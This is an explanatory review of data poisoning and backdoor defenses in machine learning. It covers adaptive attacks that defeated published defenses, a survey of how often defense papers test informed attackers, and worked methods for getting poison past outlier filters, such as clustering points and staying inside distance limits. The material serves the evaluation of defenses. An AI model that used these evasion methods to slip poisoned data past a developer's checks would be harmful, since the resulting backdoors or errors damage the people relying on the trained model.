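# Poisoning and Backdoor Defenses Broken After Publication: The Record and What It Shows

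## What poisoning defenses claim and what counts as breaking one

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model misbehaves. Attackers can do this because developers scrape text and images from websites that anyone can edit, and retrain spam filters on mail that strangers send. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

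Researchers have proposed many defenses against poisoning. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how the field tests its own work, collected 183 papers on defenses against backdoors alone, which are one of a poisoner's three possible goals. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. A defense usually looks strong in the paper that introduces it, but a number of them later failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Whether such a failure counts as a break depends on what the designers had claimed and what the attacker had to do.

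### What poisoners want

An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of SpamBayes, an email filter that learns which words are typical of spam. If an attacker fills spam messages with words common in ordinary mail, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts classifying legitimate mail as spam.

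A targeted attack changes the predictions on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system recognizes a particular digit when a particular person says it.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a street-sign classifier that works correctly except when a stop sign carries the trigger, which makes it classify the sign as a speed limit. This attacker has to tamper with the training data and later place the trigger in the field, where it will be part of the model's input.

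NIST points out that indiscriminate damage usually shows up in ordinary performance statistics. A model with a backdoor can pass every routine accuracy test, which may be why so much of the defense literature concerns backdoors.

Attackers also differ in what they can control. A poison-only attacker can alter some of the training data but does not control training. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. A training-control attacker trains the model and hands it to the victim, as a dishonest contractor might. Some poison-only attackers cannot choose labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software labels the file as malicious or benign. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label.

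### Where a defense can act

The defender can first act before training, by filtering the data. The reasoning, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that poisoned examples must differ from the others to have any effect, so the defender looks for outliers and removes them. Some filters compare the raw inputs, while others compare latent representations, the vectors of internal activations that a network computes for its inputs.

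A defender who controls training can instead change the training procedure so that a few bad examples have little effect. One method splits the data into many small subsets, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote, so a few poisoned examples can change only a few votes.

After training, the defender can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early and widely copied method, searches for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign many different inputs to the same class, on the assumption that such a pattern resembles the trigger. If the search finds one, the defender can try to repair the model by pruning parts of the network or training it further on clean data.

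Screening inputs is the last resort, and the only one of these defenses available to a customer who uses the model through an online service. One method superimposes other images on the input and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction for a normal input changes, while a trigger tends to keep it the same.

In the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of defenses act after training, 33% act during it, and few act before it. Each defense relies on some assumption about how poison behaves, and an informed attacker targets that assumption. A defense may assume, for example, that poison lies far from the clean data, that the model learns it unusually fast, or that the trigger is small and stays in one place.

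### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually measure backdoor attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wants. For targeted attacks, ASR is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model gets wrong in that way. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Indiscriminate attacks have no trigger or chosen inputs, so researchers measure how much they raise the error on ordinary test data.

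A low ASR means little without the clean accuracy, because a model that no longer classifies anything well also has a low ASR. When Abad and colleagues tested existing defenses against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, on a standard set of small images in 100 classes, some defenses lowered the ASR only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Another defense, Trap and Replace, left a higher ASR of about 22% but kept clean accuracy at about 53%, which made the model far more useful as a classifier. Papers do not always report both figures. They gave an ASR for about 65% of the defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, and clean accuracy for about 48% and 39%, respectively.

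### An attacker who has read the paper

Every claim of security comes with a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker and defender know and can do. The standard argument for taking threat models seriously comes from the neighboring field of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at test time so that a trained model misclassifies them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense. It argues that without one, a security claim either can't be tested or can be trivially refuted by imagining an attacker with unlimited powers.

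A non-adaptive attack is designed without regard to the defense under test and is typically already in the literature. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of that defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on adversarial examples, adds two conditions: the attacker starts work after the defense is completely specified, and only the threat model restricts the attacker. The adaptive attacker therefore has extra knowledge but no extra control over the data. Cinà and colleagues explain that adapting to a poisoning defense often means finding a component it depends on, such as a threshold, and shaping the poison so that it passes as harmless.

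Carlini and colleagues base this requirement on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system, but the algorithm itself does not qualify. The assumption is reasonable for published defenses, since about 80% of the papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues came with source code.

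Existing attacks are also a weak test of a new defense because researchers tuned them against existing defenses. They may fail against the new one for reasons unrelated to security, and a small adjustment may make them work. Running many random tests doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, whereas an adversary searches for it directly. They conclude that a defense must resist non-adaptive attacks but that testing against such attacks is "of very limited utility", and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense.

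This attacker may be unrealistically well informed when an attack needs the victim's private data, but that objection is much weaker when the attack needs only the published method. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, let their attacker see the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and they acknowledge that a real attacker might lack some of this. Their results show that attacks designed around a defense can do far more damage than existing ones. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters they studied, while attacks designed around those filters raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data.

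The norm of testing against adaptive attacks has since spread well beyond image classifiers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies commands hidden in material that a language model reads, uses non-adaptive attacks as a baseline and then tests adaptive ones. Poisoning researchers follow the norm unevenly. By Abad and colleagues' count, about 58% of backdoor defenses came with any adaptive test. Even when a paper includes one, it may not be among the main experiments. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) assumes in its main experiments that the attacker knows nothing about the defense, and tests an informed attacker in an appendix.

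### Three grades of failure

People use "broken" for results that vary widely in seriousness. In the most serious case, a defense is *defeated within its threat model*, meaning that an adaptive attack succeeds against it without violating its assumptions. If the designers claimed protection against anyone who controls up to 1% of the training data, and an attacker who controls 1% or less implants a backdoor despite the defense, the claim is false.

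A defense is *defeated under a stronger threat model* when an attack succeeds using powers that the defense did not claim to withstand. For example, the attacker might need to control 10% of the data, or to control training as well. Carlini and colleagues consider such an attack useful research but not a break, because nobody claimed the defense would stop it. Real attackers need not stay within the threat model, though, so the result may still matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to deploy the defense.

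A defense has *failed on re-test* when it does badly in a new setting against existing attacks that were not tailored to it. Abad and colleagues tested a defense that sorts training data into mutually compatible clusters and found that BadNets still had an attack success rate of 93.8%. BadNets, a 2017 attack that stamps a fixed patch on images, is one of the simplest backdoor attacks. NIST cites a similar finding that two filters, which look for outliers and clusters in latent representations, were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. A re-test failure shows that the original results do not carry over to the new setting. The cause may be a brittle method or settings that the new experimenters chose badly, and the failure reveals little about what a determined attacker could do.

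The boundaries are unclear in practice because many papers describe their threat model loosely, so readers have to judge what the designers meant to claim.

### One filter, two results

An invented example shows how the same defense can be judged both a success and a failure. A developer collects 10,000 photographs, 1,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker has supplied 100 of the 1,000 pictures labeled "truck", so the poisoning rate is 1%. Each of the 100 shows an object other than a truck, with a small yellow square in the corner. The developer trains a model on all 10,000 photographs, then tests it on 1,000 new pictures of objects other than trucks, all with the yellow square. The model labels 950 of them "truck".

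A researcher now proposes a filter that measures how far each picture's latent representation lies from the average of its class and discards the farthest 20% in every class. The filter removes 200 "trucks", including 95 of the poisoned ones, and the five that remain are too few to teach the model the trigger. The ASR drops to 2%. Clean accuracy falls slightly because the filter also discards good photographs.

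Another attacker, who has read the paper, also controls 100 pictures but chooses them so that their latent representations lie among those of real trucks. The filter discards 20 of them, the same rate at which it discards pictures overall, so it works no better against this attack than discarding pictures at random.

| Test | Poisoned pictures left | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, old attack | 100 | 95% | 94% |
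| Filter, old attack | 5 | 2% | 92% |
| Filter, adaptive attack | 80 | 90% | 92% |

The first researcher can truthfully report that the filter cut the ASR from 95% to 2%, and the second can say just as truthfully that an adaptive attack still reached 90%. If the filter's designer claimed to stop any poison-only attacker with 1% of the data, the adaptive attack defeats the filter within its threat model. If the attacker had needed 1,000 pictures, the filter would have been defeated only under a stronger threat model than the designer's. If a hospital tested the filter on X-rays against the old attack and measured an ASR of 60%, the filter would have failed on re-test.

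### Why a high number proves more than a low one

Designers seldom claim merely to stop one named attack. What they claim, or let readers infer, is general: for every attack *a* in the set *A* that the threat model allows, the ASR stays below some level, say 5%. That is a claim about a maximum,

max ASR(*a*) ≤ 5%, over all *a* in *A*.

An experiment measures the ASR of one or a few attacks, and no single measurement can exceed the maximum. The 90% result in the example therefore shows that the maximum is at least 90%, which refutes the general claim. The 2% result shows only that the maximum is at least 2%, which is consistent with the claim but equally consistent with a much higher maximum. A high ASR does need checking, since the experimenter may have run the defense with the wrong settings or used an attack outside the threat model. It also doesn't refute narrower claims, such as the claim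 that the filter stops the old attack.

Experience with adversarial examples suggests that a low ASR against an adaptive attack does not establish that a defense works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all thirteen, although their designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. An adaptive test is only as good as the attack it uses, and the person who writes that attack has usually just spent months making the defense work.

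*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) proposes a defense that relies on the tendency of models to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and steers that early learning into a separate branch of the network. One of the paper's adaptive tests uses an attack built to slow the learning of poisoned examples. The attack reached an ASR of 99.99% without the defense and 0% with it, while clean accuracy rose from 88.23% to 94.49% with the defense. The 99.99% shows that the attack works against an undefended model. But the same team designed both the attack and the defense, and this result covers only one way of exploiting the defense's central assumption, on one small-image dataset and one network. Someone else may find another way. Only certified defenses come with a proof, so for other defenses, confidence in a low ASR has to come from the number of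 capable people who have tried to raise it and failed.

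## How many defense papers test an attacker who knows the defense

The figure of about 58% for adaptive testing comes from the survey that Abad and colleagues released in November 2025. They looked for every backdoor-defense paper published between 2018 and 2025 at four security conferences (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI), and found 181. They added two papers from other venues, Fine-Pruning and STRIP, because later papers so often compare against them.

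They filled in a spreadsheet by hand for each of the 183 papers. It records the datasets, network types, attacks and poisoning rates in the experiments, and what the defender can see and change. Separate entries record whether the paper tested an adaptive attacker and what the attacker knows about the defense. Their description of the method doesn't include a rule for what counts as adaptive or mention a second reader who checked the entries.

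### What the survey counted

About 58% of the 183 defense papers consider an adaptive attacker, which leaves about 77 with no adaptive test. The share was about 55% at the AI conferences (roughly 73 of 133 papers) and 67% at the security conferences (roughly 32 of 48), so some 60 of the papers without an adaptive test come from AI conferences. The gap between the two communities is small in number of papers. If the security conferences had matched the AI rate, about six fewer of their papers would have had an adaptive test.

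The missing tests don't all come from the field's early years, before the norm had spread. Only nine of the 183 papers appeared before 2021, while 135 appeared in 2023 or later. At least 29 of those 135 lacked an adaptive test, even if all 48 earlier papers lacked one too. These counts put the share of papers with an adaptive test since 2023 somewhere between 43% and 79%, which is too wide a range to show whether practice has improved.

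The spreadsheet could show whether adaptive testing has become more common, because it records the year of each paper and whether it has an adaptive test. In the paper itself, Abad and colleagues break the 58% down by type of conference rather than by year. They describe the spreadsheet as public, but a footnote says the code and additional results will be released after the paper is accepted. They also compare their work with five earlier surveys and benchmarks. By their account, none of these tracked adaptive attackers, so the older surveys don't provide a baseline.

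The survey covers nine conferences and leaves out journals, other conferences, and NeurIPS 2025, which had not yet taken place. Abad and colleagues note that the full literature is much larger. The nine conferences are selective, so adaptive testing may be rarer elsewhere, but the survey can't confirm that.

### "Almost never" or 58%

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that defenses are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers who are aware of the defense mechanism". This is inconsistent with their conclusion, where they write that only 58% consider adaptive attackers. In the introduction they also write that running time is "almost never" reported, and they later find that about 5% of papers report it.

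Perhaps "consider" covers papers that discuss an informed attacker without testing one, in which case the 58% is compatible with a much lower rate of testing. But the spreadsheet entry records whether the paper tested an adaptive attacker, so this explanation works only if the coders counted some discussion as testing.

A more promising explanation is that the count may include any attack called "adaptive", while the sentence in the introduction is about attackers who know the defense in question. Abad and colleagues use the word loosely elsewhere. They write that they re-evaluated defenses against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but all five attacks in their experiments came from the existing literature. If the coding was equally loose, most papers could report an adaptive test even though few tested an attacker who had studied that particular defense.

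The introduction may also simply be exaggerated. The paper's summaries are careless in at least one other place. According to the introduction, over 73% of defenses use MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small, easy images, but the conclusion states that 73% use *only* those collections. That is a much stronger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that most papers use three datasets.

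Exaggeration seems the most likely explanation, though the loose definition may have contributed. The 58% at least comes from a count. But the survey doesn't measure how many of the tests were run by someone trying to beat the particular defense, so the 58% is best read as an upper limit on that kind of testing.

### Three tests that designers ran on their own defenses

Individual papers show that a "yes" in the spreadsheet could cover a wide range of tests. Three teams tested their own defenses for training a clean model on poisoned data. All three used CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and ResNet-18, a common image network, and reported attack success rates close to zero against attacks they called adaptive.

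*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that sorts the training images into a trusted pool and a suspect pool, and updates the pools throughout training. The model trains on the trusted images with their labels and on the suspect images without them, so it has little chance to connect a trigger with the attacker's label. Some clean images are hard to classify, and at first they look much like poisoned images because the model gets both wrong. To separate the two, the defense trains a temporary copy of the model for one pass over all the data. The copy learns the poisoned images almost at once because they share a trigger. It learns the hard clean images much more slowly, and those go into the trusted pool.

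An attacker who knew this would want poison that models learn slowly, and Gao and colleagues built an attack to produce it. Their attacker can see the whole dataset and knows the network's architecture but can't interfere with training. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 1.4% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.6%. The researchers also attacked a different part of the method, using poisoned images whose latent representations resemble those of the target class, and the defense reduced that attack's success rate from 99.9% to 1.5%.

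In an appendix, Gao and colleagues ran the slow-learning attack at four trigger strengths, against their own defense and two older ones that also separate clean from poisoned data during training. Against Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates the images that a model learns fastest, the attack's success rate exceeded 99% at three of the four strengths. Against DBD, the other older defense, it reached 99.9% at the highest strength. The new defense kept the rate below 1.5% at all four strengths, and this result is stronger evidence for the defense because the same attack succeeded against similar ones.

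Even so, the test may not show how the defense performs when its assumption is false. Gao and colleagues tuned the trigger on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains in advance, and they suspect that the defense succeeded because the trigger's effect carried over poorly to the victim's model. If they are right, the victim's model still learned the poison quickly, and the result shows only that one attempt to violate the assumption failed. They tried two ways of training the surrogate, and the ASR stayed below 5% with both. Their threat model seems to allow a harder test, in which the attacker rehearses the entire defense, including its changing pools.

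Passing this test also did not guarantee good results against older attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* retests the 2023 defense on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Five existing attacks reached an average ASR of 55%. One of them, a 2017 attack that blends a faint second image into the picture, reached 92.84%.

The 2023 defense may have failed the re-test because it had too few images known to be clean. It normally starts with ten per class. When Gao and colleagues cut this to one per class on CIFAR-10, the same blending attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. The re-testers state that they gave the defense 0.2% of the training data as known-clean images in their main experiments. If they kept that share on CIFAR-100, the defense had one image per class, or 900 fewer in total than normal. By the usual grades, the result still counts as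 a failure on re-test.

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, ran a weaker kind of test. Their defense, MeCa, relies on the observation that small disturbances to an image change a backdoored model's prediction less when the image is poisoned than when it is clean. MeCa uses this difference to find some images that are probably clean and repeatedly makes the model unlearn them, until the model does little except respond to the trigger. Any training image that this damaged model misclassifies counts as clean, and MeCa trains a new model on those images.

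In their section on adaptive attacks, Pu and colleagues describe adversaries who design attacks to escape MeCa, but they test it against three attacks from earlier papers, TaCT, AdaptiveBlend and AdaptivePatch. Researchers developed these to evade other defenses by making the backdoor harder to separate from the model's normal behavior. None of the three targets the stability that MeCa looks for, so they are not adaptive attacks against MeCa.

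The attacks were also weak to begin with. MeCa kept the ASR below 1% in all twelve combinations of attack and dataset, but on CIFAR-10 the three attacks reached only 63.2%, 53.3% and 37.3% without any defense. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TaCT reached only 13.65% without a defense. Pu and colleagues call a defense successful if the ASR ends up under 20%, and TaCT was already below that threshold on Tiny ImageNet.

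An obvious first step for an attacker who knows the defense would be to lower the poisoning rate, which would also help the attack stay hidden. The mathematical argument for MeCa's central observation concerns the limit in which poisoned images become about as numerous as clean ones, and the experiments use poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. A lower rate would be further from the case that the argument covers. Abad and colleagues found that 1% is one of the two most common poisoning rates in the literature.

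The decoy-shortcut paper, from August 2026, follows the better practice of attacking the defense's own assumptions. Besides the slow-learning attack described earlier, its designers tried an attack meant to keep the poison out of the side branch, which the defense discards after training. This worked on the model used to develop the attack, where the ASR was 99.84% through the main network but only 55.59% through the branch. With the defense in place, the ASR was 0.01%, but the branch had still absorbed the poison first, so the attack had again failed to create the condition it was supposed to test. Like Gao and colleagues, the designers attributed this to poor transfer from one model to another.

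The starting figures in this paper also call for caution. In the slow-learning test, clean accuracy was about six points higher with the defense than without it, and a defense would not normally add that much. More likely, the two figures come from different kinds of training run. The attack tunes its triggers while training a model for ten passes over the data, whereas the defense normally trains for 200. The ASR of 99.99% without the defense would then come from the model used to tune the triggers, and the 0% with it from a new model trained from scratch.

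The designers suggest that the triggers work less well on a model retrained from random starting weights. If so, an undefended model trained from scratch on the same poisoned images might also show a lower ASR, and some of the drop to 0% would not be due to the defense. The 2023 test seems to avoid this problem, because its undefended model was about as accurate as the other fully trained models in that paper.

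| Defense paper | What the attack was built to exploit | ASR without defense | ASR with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Poison is learned quickly | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | Training without labels removes the backdoor | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Pu and colleagues | Weaknesses of other defenses (three attacks) | 63.2%, 53.3%, 37.3% | 0% for all three |
| *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* | Poison is learned quickly | 99.99% | 0% |
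| *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* | The side branch absorbs poison first | 99.84% | 0.01% |

### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

All three papers would count as "yes" by their section headings, but MeCa would count as "no" if the attack had to target the defense under test. A yes or no would also leave out that Gao and colleagues tried their attack on rival defenses, and that the decoy-shortcut paper may lack a proper baseline.

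The effect on the headline figure could be large. If, for illustration, a third of the roughly 106 papers with an adaptive test had used only borrowed attacks, as MeCa did, the share with a genuine adaptive test would be about 39%.

Published self-tests are also subject to a selection effect that no coding scheme can remove. A team whose own attack succeeds will probably repair the defense before submitting the paper, or never submit it. The tests that are published will therefore tend to show a low ASR whether the attacks were strong or weak. Abad and colleagues similarly write that an adaptive test "alone does not suffice to demonstrate the effectiveness of the defense". Most of the thirteen adversarial-example defenses that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had been published with such tests.

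The defenses in the 77 papers without such a test may still work well against an attacker who knows them, but readers don't know whether they do. Some of these papers may not need the test, because they present certified defenses. The survey lists certified accuracy among the measures that papers report, so its sample includes at least some work on certified defenses.

The count shows that reviewers at leading conferences have regularly accepted backdoor defense papers that report no experiment with an informed attacker, and most of those papers are probably recent. To measure how strong the tests were, a survey would have to record who designed each attack and for which defense, how well it worked on an undefended model trained in the same way, and whether it produced the condition it was meant to produce. This takes much longer than recording a yes or no, because the coder has to understand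 each defense well enough to see how it might fail.

The survey also covers only backdoors, so we can't apply its 58% to defenses against indiscriminate or targeted poisoning, such as the filters that Koh and colleagues attacked. Their experiments measured how particular filters fared against an informed attacker, which a count of published tests can't do, but not how many designers of such filters had already tried such an attack.

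## Attacks on outlier filters for training data

Data sanitization means filtering suspicious points out of the training data. The defender scores every point for how unusual it is, discards the points with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. According to Koh and colleagues, the term entered machine learning in 2008 with a filter by Cretu and colleagues. That filter trains a separate model on each period of the data's history and combines their votes to decide which training points look suspicious. It assumes that an attack is brief and affects only a few of the models, so an attacker could violate this assumption by spreading the poison over a longer period.

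### Testing points one at a time

Another early filter, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), removes training points that harm the model. Nelson and colleagues proposed it in 2008 to protect spam filters, in one of the first papers on data poisoning. The defender trains a model on trusted emails, trains it again with one new email added, and rejects that email if it makes the model noticeably worse. This requires a sizable set of clean emails to test on, and the number of models to train grows in proportion to the number of emails.

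RONI's weakness is that it tests emails one at a time. Suppose the defender rejects any email whose addition causes more than two extra mistakes on 1,000 test messages. An attacker who wants the spam filter to block a competitor's bid for a contract sends 50 emails, each of which makes the bid's wording look slightly more like spam. No single email causes more than one extra mistake, so all 50 pass, and together they make the filter block the bid.

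Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, built StingRay, a clean-label attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker measures the harm each poisoned example does alone and discards any that does too much. Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on an image classifier, a detector of malicious Android apps, a system that predicts software exploits, and one that predicts data breaches. They report that it bypasses RONI.

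They also report that it bypasses tRONI, a variant they designed to catch targeted attacks. tRONI assumes the defender already knows which input the model got wrong and the right answer for it, which is a large advantage. The defender trains several models on small random samples of the data, adds the same training point to each sample, retrains, and rejects the point if enough of the new models get that input wrong. The samples are small so that a single point has more influence. But tRONI still tests points one at a time, so it can miss poisoned points that work only in combination.

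StingRay is an adaptive attack, but it doesn't clearly defeat RONI within RONI's original threat model. Suciu and colleagues considered a clean test set unrealistic, so they replaced the original method with a version that doesn't need one and filters repeatedly with increasingly strict limits. The attacker's goal was also different. Nelson and colleagues designed RONI for poison that makes a spam filter worse overall, whereas StingRay is meant to change one prediction without affecting the rest. The result is better evidence against testing points individually than against RONI as originally intended.

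### Five ways to score a point

Koh and colleagues tested five filters that need no trusted data, chosen to cover a broad range of approaches. With these filters, the defender works out what is normal from the whole training set, including any poison in it. The tests used two-class tasks and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary.

Each training point has a list of features *x*, such as word counts, and a label *y*, which is +1 or −1. Each filter computes a score *s*(*x*, *y*) and discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class.

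| Filter | Score *s*(*x*, *y*) | Which points score high |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class center | ‖*x* − *μ_y*‖ | Points far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Absolute value of (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)ᵀ(*x* − *μ_y*) | Points far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | max(0, 1 − *y θ*₀ᵀ*x*) | Points that a model trained on the unfiltered data fits badly |
| SVD | ‖(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*x*‖ | Points that don't follow the main patterns in the data |
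| Nearest neighbors | Distance from *x* to its fifth-nearest neighbor | Isolated points |

Here *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the averages of the two classes, *μ_y* is the average of the point's own class, and *θ*₀ denotes the parameters of the model trained without filtering. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the few directions that account for most of the data. The columns of *V* are those directions, *I* is the identity matrix, and the SVD score measures how much of *x* lies outside those directions.

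### The filter becomes a constraint

An attacker who knows the filter can treat its limits as rules to obey. Call the clean data *D_c*, the poison *D_p*, and the region that the filter accepts *F*. In slightly simplified form, the attacker solves this problem:

maximize *L*(*θ*; *D*_test) over all choices of *D_p*

subject to |*D_p*| = *ε*|*D_c*| and *D_p* ⊆ *F*,

where *F* is the region accepted by the filter after fitting it to *D_c* ∪ *D_p*, and *θ* is the model that minimizes the training loss on *D_c* ∪ *D_p*.

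The attacker wants the trained model to do as badly as possible on the test data. The first constraint limits the number of poisoned points to a fraction *ε* of the clean data, with *ε* at most 3% in the main experiments. The second requires every poisoned point to pass the filter.

The problem is hard because the poison affects test error only through the model that the defender trains, and the set of points the filter accepts also depends on the poison. Since solving it exactly is infeasible, Koh and colleagues developed three approximate attacks, called influence, KKT and min-max. The KKT and min-max attacks begin by choosing a bad model that makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that would lead training toward that model. Such poison can fit the bad model well, so the loss filter, which relies on poison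 fitting badly, is unlikely to remove it.

### Clusters look normal

The first reason the filters fail is that some are sensitive to small groups of points. For example, suppose the nearest-neighbor filter is applied to one-dimensional data, where one class has ten clean points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11, with an average of 5.6. In this simplified version, the filter scores each point by its distance to its second-nearest neighbor and discards the point with the highest score.

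If an attacker adds one point at 30, its two nearest neighbors are at 11 and 9, so its score is 21. No clean point scores above 3, so the filter discards the poisoned point and the average stays at 5.6.

If the attacker instead adds three points, at 30, 30.1 and 30.2, each has two close neighbors. Their scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, lower than the score of any clean point. The clean point at 11 now has the highest score, 3, so the filter discards it. All three poisoned points stay, and the average of the remaining points is about 11.3.

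The example uses far more poison than an attacker would usually control, but the method also works with less. With the five neighbors used in the experiments, a cluster of six poisoned points is enough to get past the filter. Three percent of the 4,137 emails in one training set is about 124, enough for 20 such clusters.

Clustering poisoned points also helps them evade the SVD and loss filters. A group of similar points can become one of the main patterns that the SVD filter treats as normal. The model is also more likely to fit clustered points, since fitting one means fitting them all, and this lowers their loss.

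Koh and colleagues proved that for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, clustering the poison doesn't make it less damaging, even though the attacker can no longer spread it over the most useful places. If the accepted region for each class is fixed and convex (it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), an attacker can reproduce the effect of any set of poisoned points with copies of just two, one from each class, without using more poison. In practice the region shifts a little when the poison changes, but usually in a direction that makes the clustered points acceptable. If a defender deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

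### Room inside the limits

The center-distance and slab filters leave too much room for harmful points inside their limits. Clustering the harmful points doesn't get them past these filters, because the filters depend on the class averages, and 3% of the data can't move those averages much when the clean points lie close together and the filter removes anything very far away.

This is easiest to see with many features. Suppose each email has 5,000 word counts, and each count is typically about one unit from its average. The squares of these differences add up, so an ordinary email lies about √5,000, or 71, units from the center. The filter has to allow that distance or it will remove ordinary mail. A poisoned email can match the average on almost every word and use the full 71 units to move in the direction that does the most damage.

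The slab filter reduces this freedom by measuring distance only along the line between the class averages. In the experiments, it lowered the error the attacker could cause by a few percentage points. The center-distance filter was essential, because without any limit on distance even a small amount of poison can change a linear model arbitrarily. The averages are so stable that the attacker hardly needed to account for the poison's effect on them. Calculating the limits once from clean data made the attack only slightly weaker than recalculating them as the poison changed.

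### What 3% poison did

Koh and colleagues tested each attack against each of the five filters and scored it by its result against the filter that worked best against it. The attacker therefore had to evade all five without knowing which one the defender would use.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
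| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |

The figures for Enron and IMDB come from the min-max attack, and those for Dogfish and MNIST-1-7 come from the influence attack. On Enron, the influence attack raised the error from 3% to 13% with only 1% poison.

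Earlier attacks did much worse, but the filters did not stop them completely. The most common kind adjusts poisoned points step by step to increase the model's error. The filters would easily catch these points in the attack's original form, so Koh and colleagues moved each point back inside the center-distance and slab limits after every step. Even then, the attack couldn't push the error on Enron above 10%. An older version of the min-max attack, also with some of the new improvements, reached 10.0% against the loss filter. Both results are well above the 3% error without poison, but less than half of what the new attacks achieved.

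Having to evade the nearest-neighbor and SVD filters barely weakened the influence attack.

The weak results on images agree with earlier theory. In 2017 Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated upper limits on the damage any attacker could do to a model protected by the center-distance and slab filters. The limits were low for MNIST-1-7 when there was little poison, and to a lesser extent for Dogfish, but not for Enron or IMDB. The new attacks succeeded mainly where the limits were too high to guarantee protection. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text data are more vulnerable because they have more features and because a flat boundary separates their classes less cleanly, but they leave the question open.

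The results refute the general claim that these filters stop small amounts of poison. The attack stayed within that claim's threat model, since the attacker added no more than 3% to the data and didn't touch the training process. The results don't refute the narrower claim that the center-distance and slab filters protect MNIST-1-7.

### How much the attacker had to know

The attacker in these experiments had the advantage of knowing the test set, and used it to construct the bad models and to choose among the resulting attacks by their test error. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants particular inputs misclassified would know those inputs anyway. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy might do nearly as well with a separate sample of similar emails, but Koh and colleagues didn't test this.

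The experiments included cases where the attacker was wrong about the training procedure. The defender either used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected or stopped training after a single pass over the data. The attacks on the Enron dataset still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. This makes sense because the loss filter depends on the trained model, so an attacker who can't predict the model can't predict which points will pass.

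The experiments are also limited to linear models, where training has a single best solution that the attacker can aim for. A neural network trained twice on the same data can end up with different parameters, so poison that works on one run may fail on the next. People might also notice the poison, because a poisoned email in this setting is a list of word counts that may not correspond to any sensible message, and its label may be wrong. The results therefore apply to data that nobody reads before training, which includes most large training sets.

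None of the five filters had access to trusted data. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues proposed a nearest-neighbor filter that measures distances only to trusted points. A cluster of poison shouldn't fool it, because the other poisoned points don't count as neighbors, but poison placed within the filter's distance limit would still pass. A defender with a large trusted set could train on that alone, and Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small one is enough for the filter to work.

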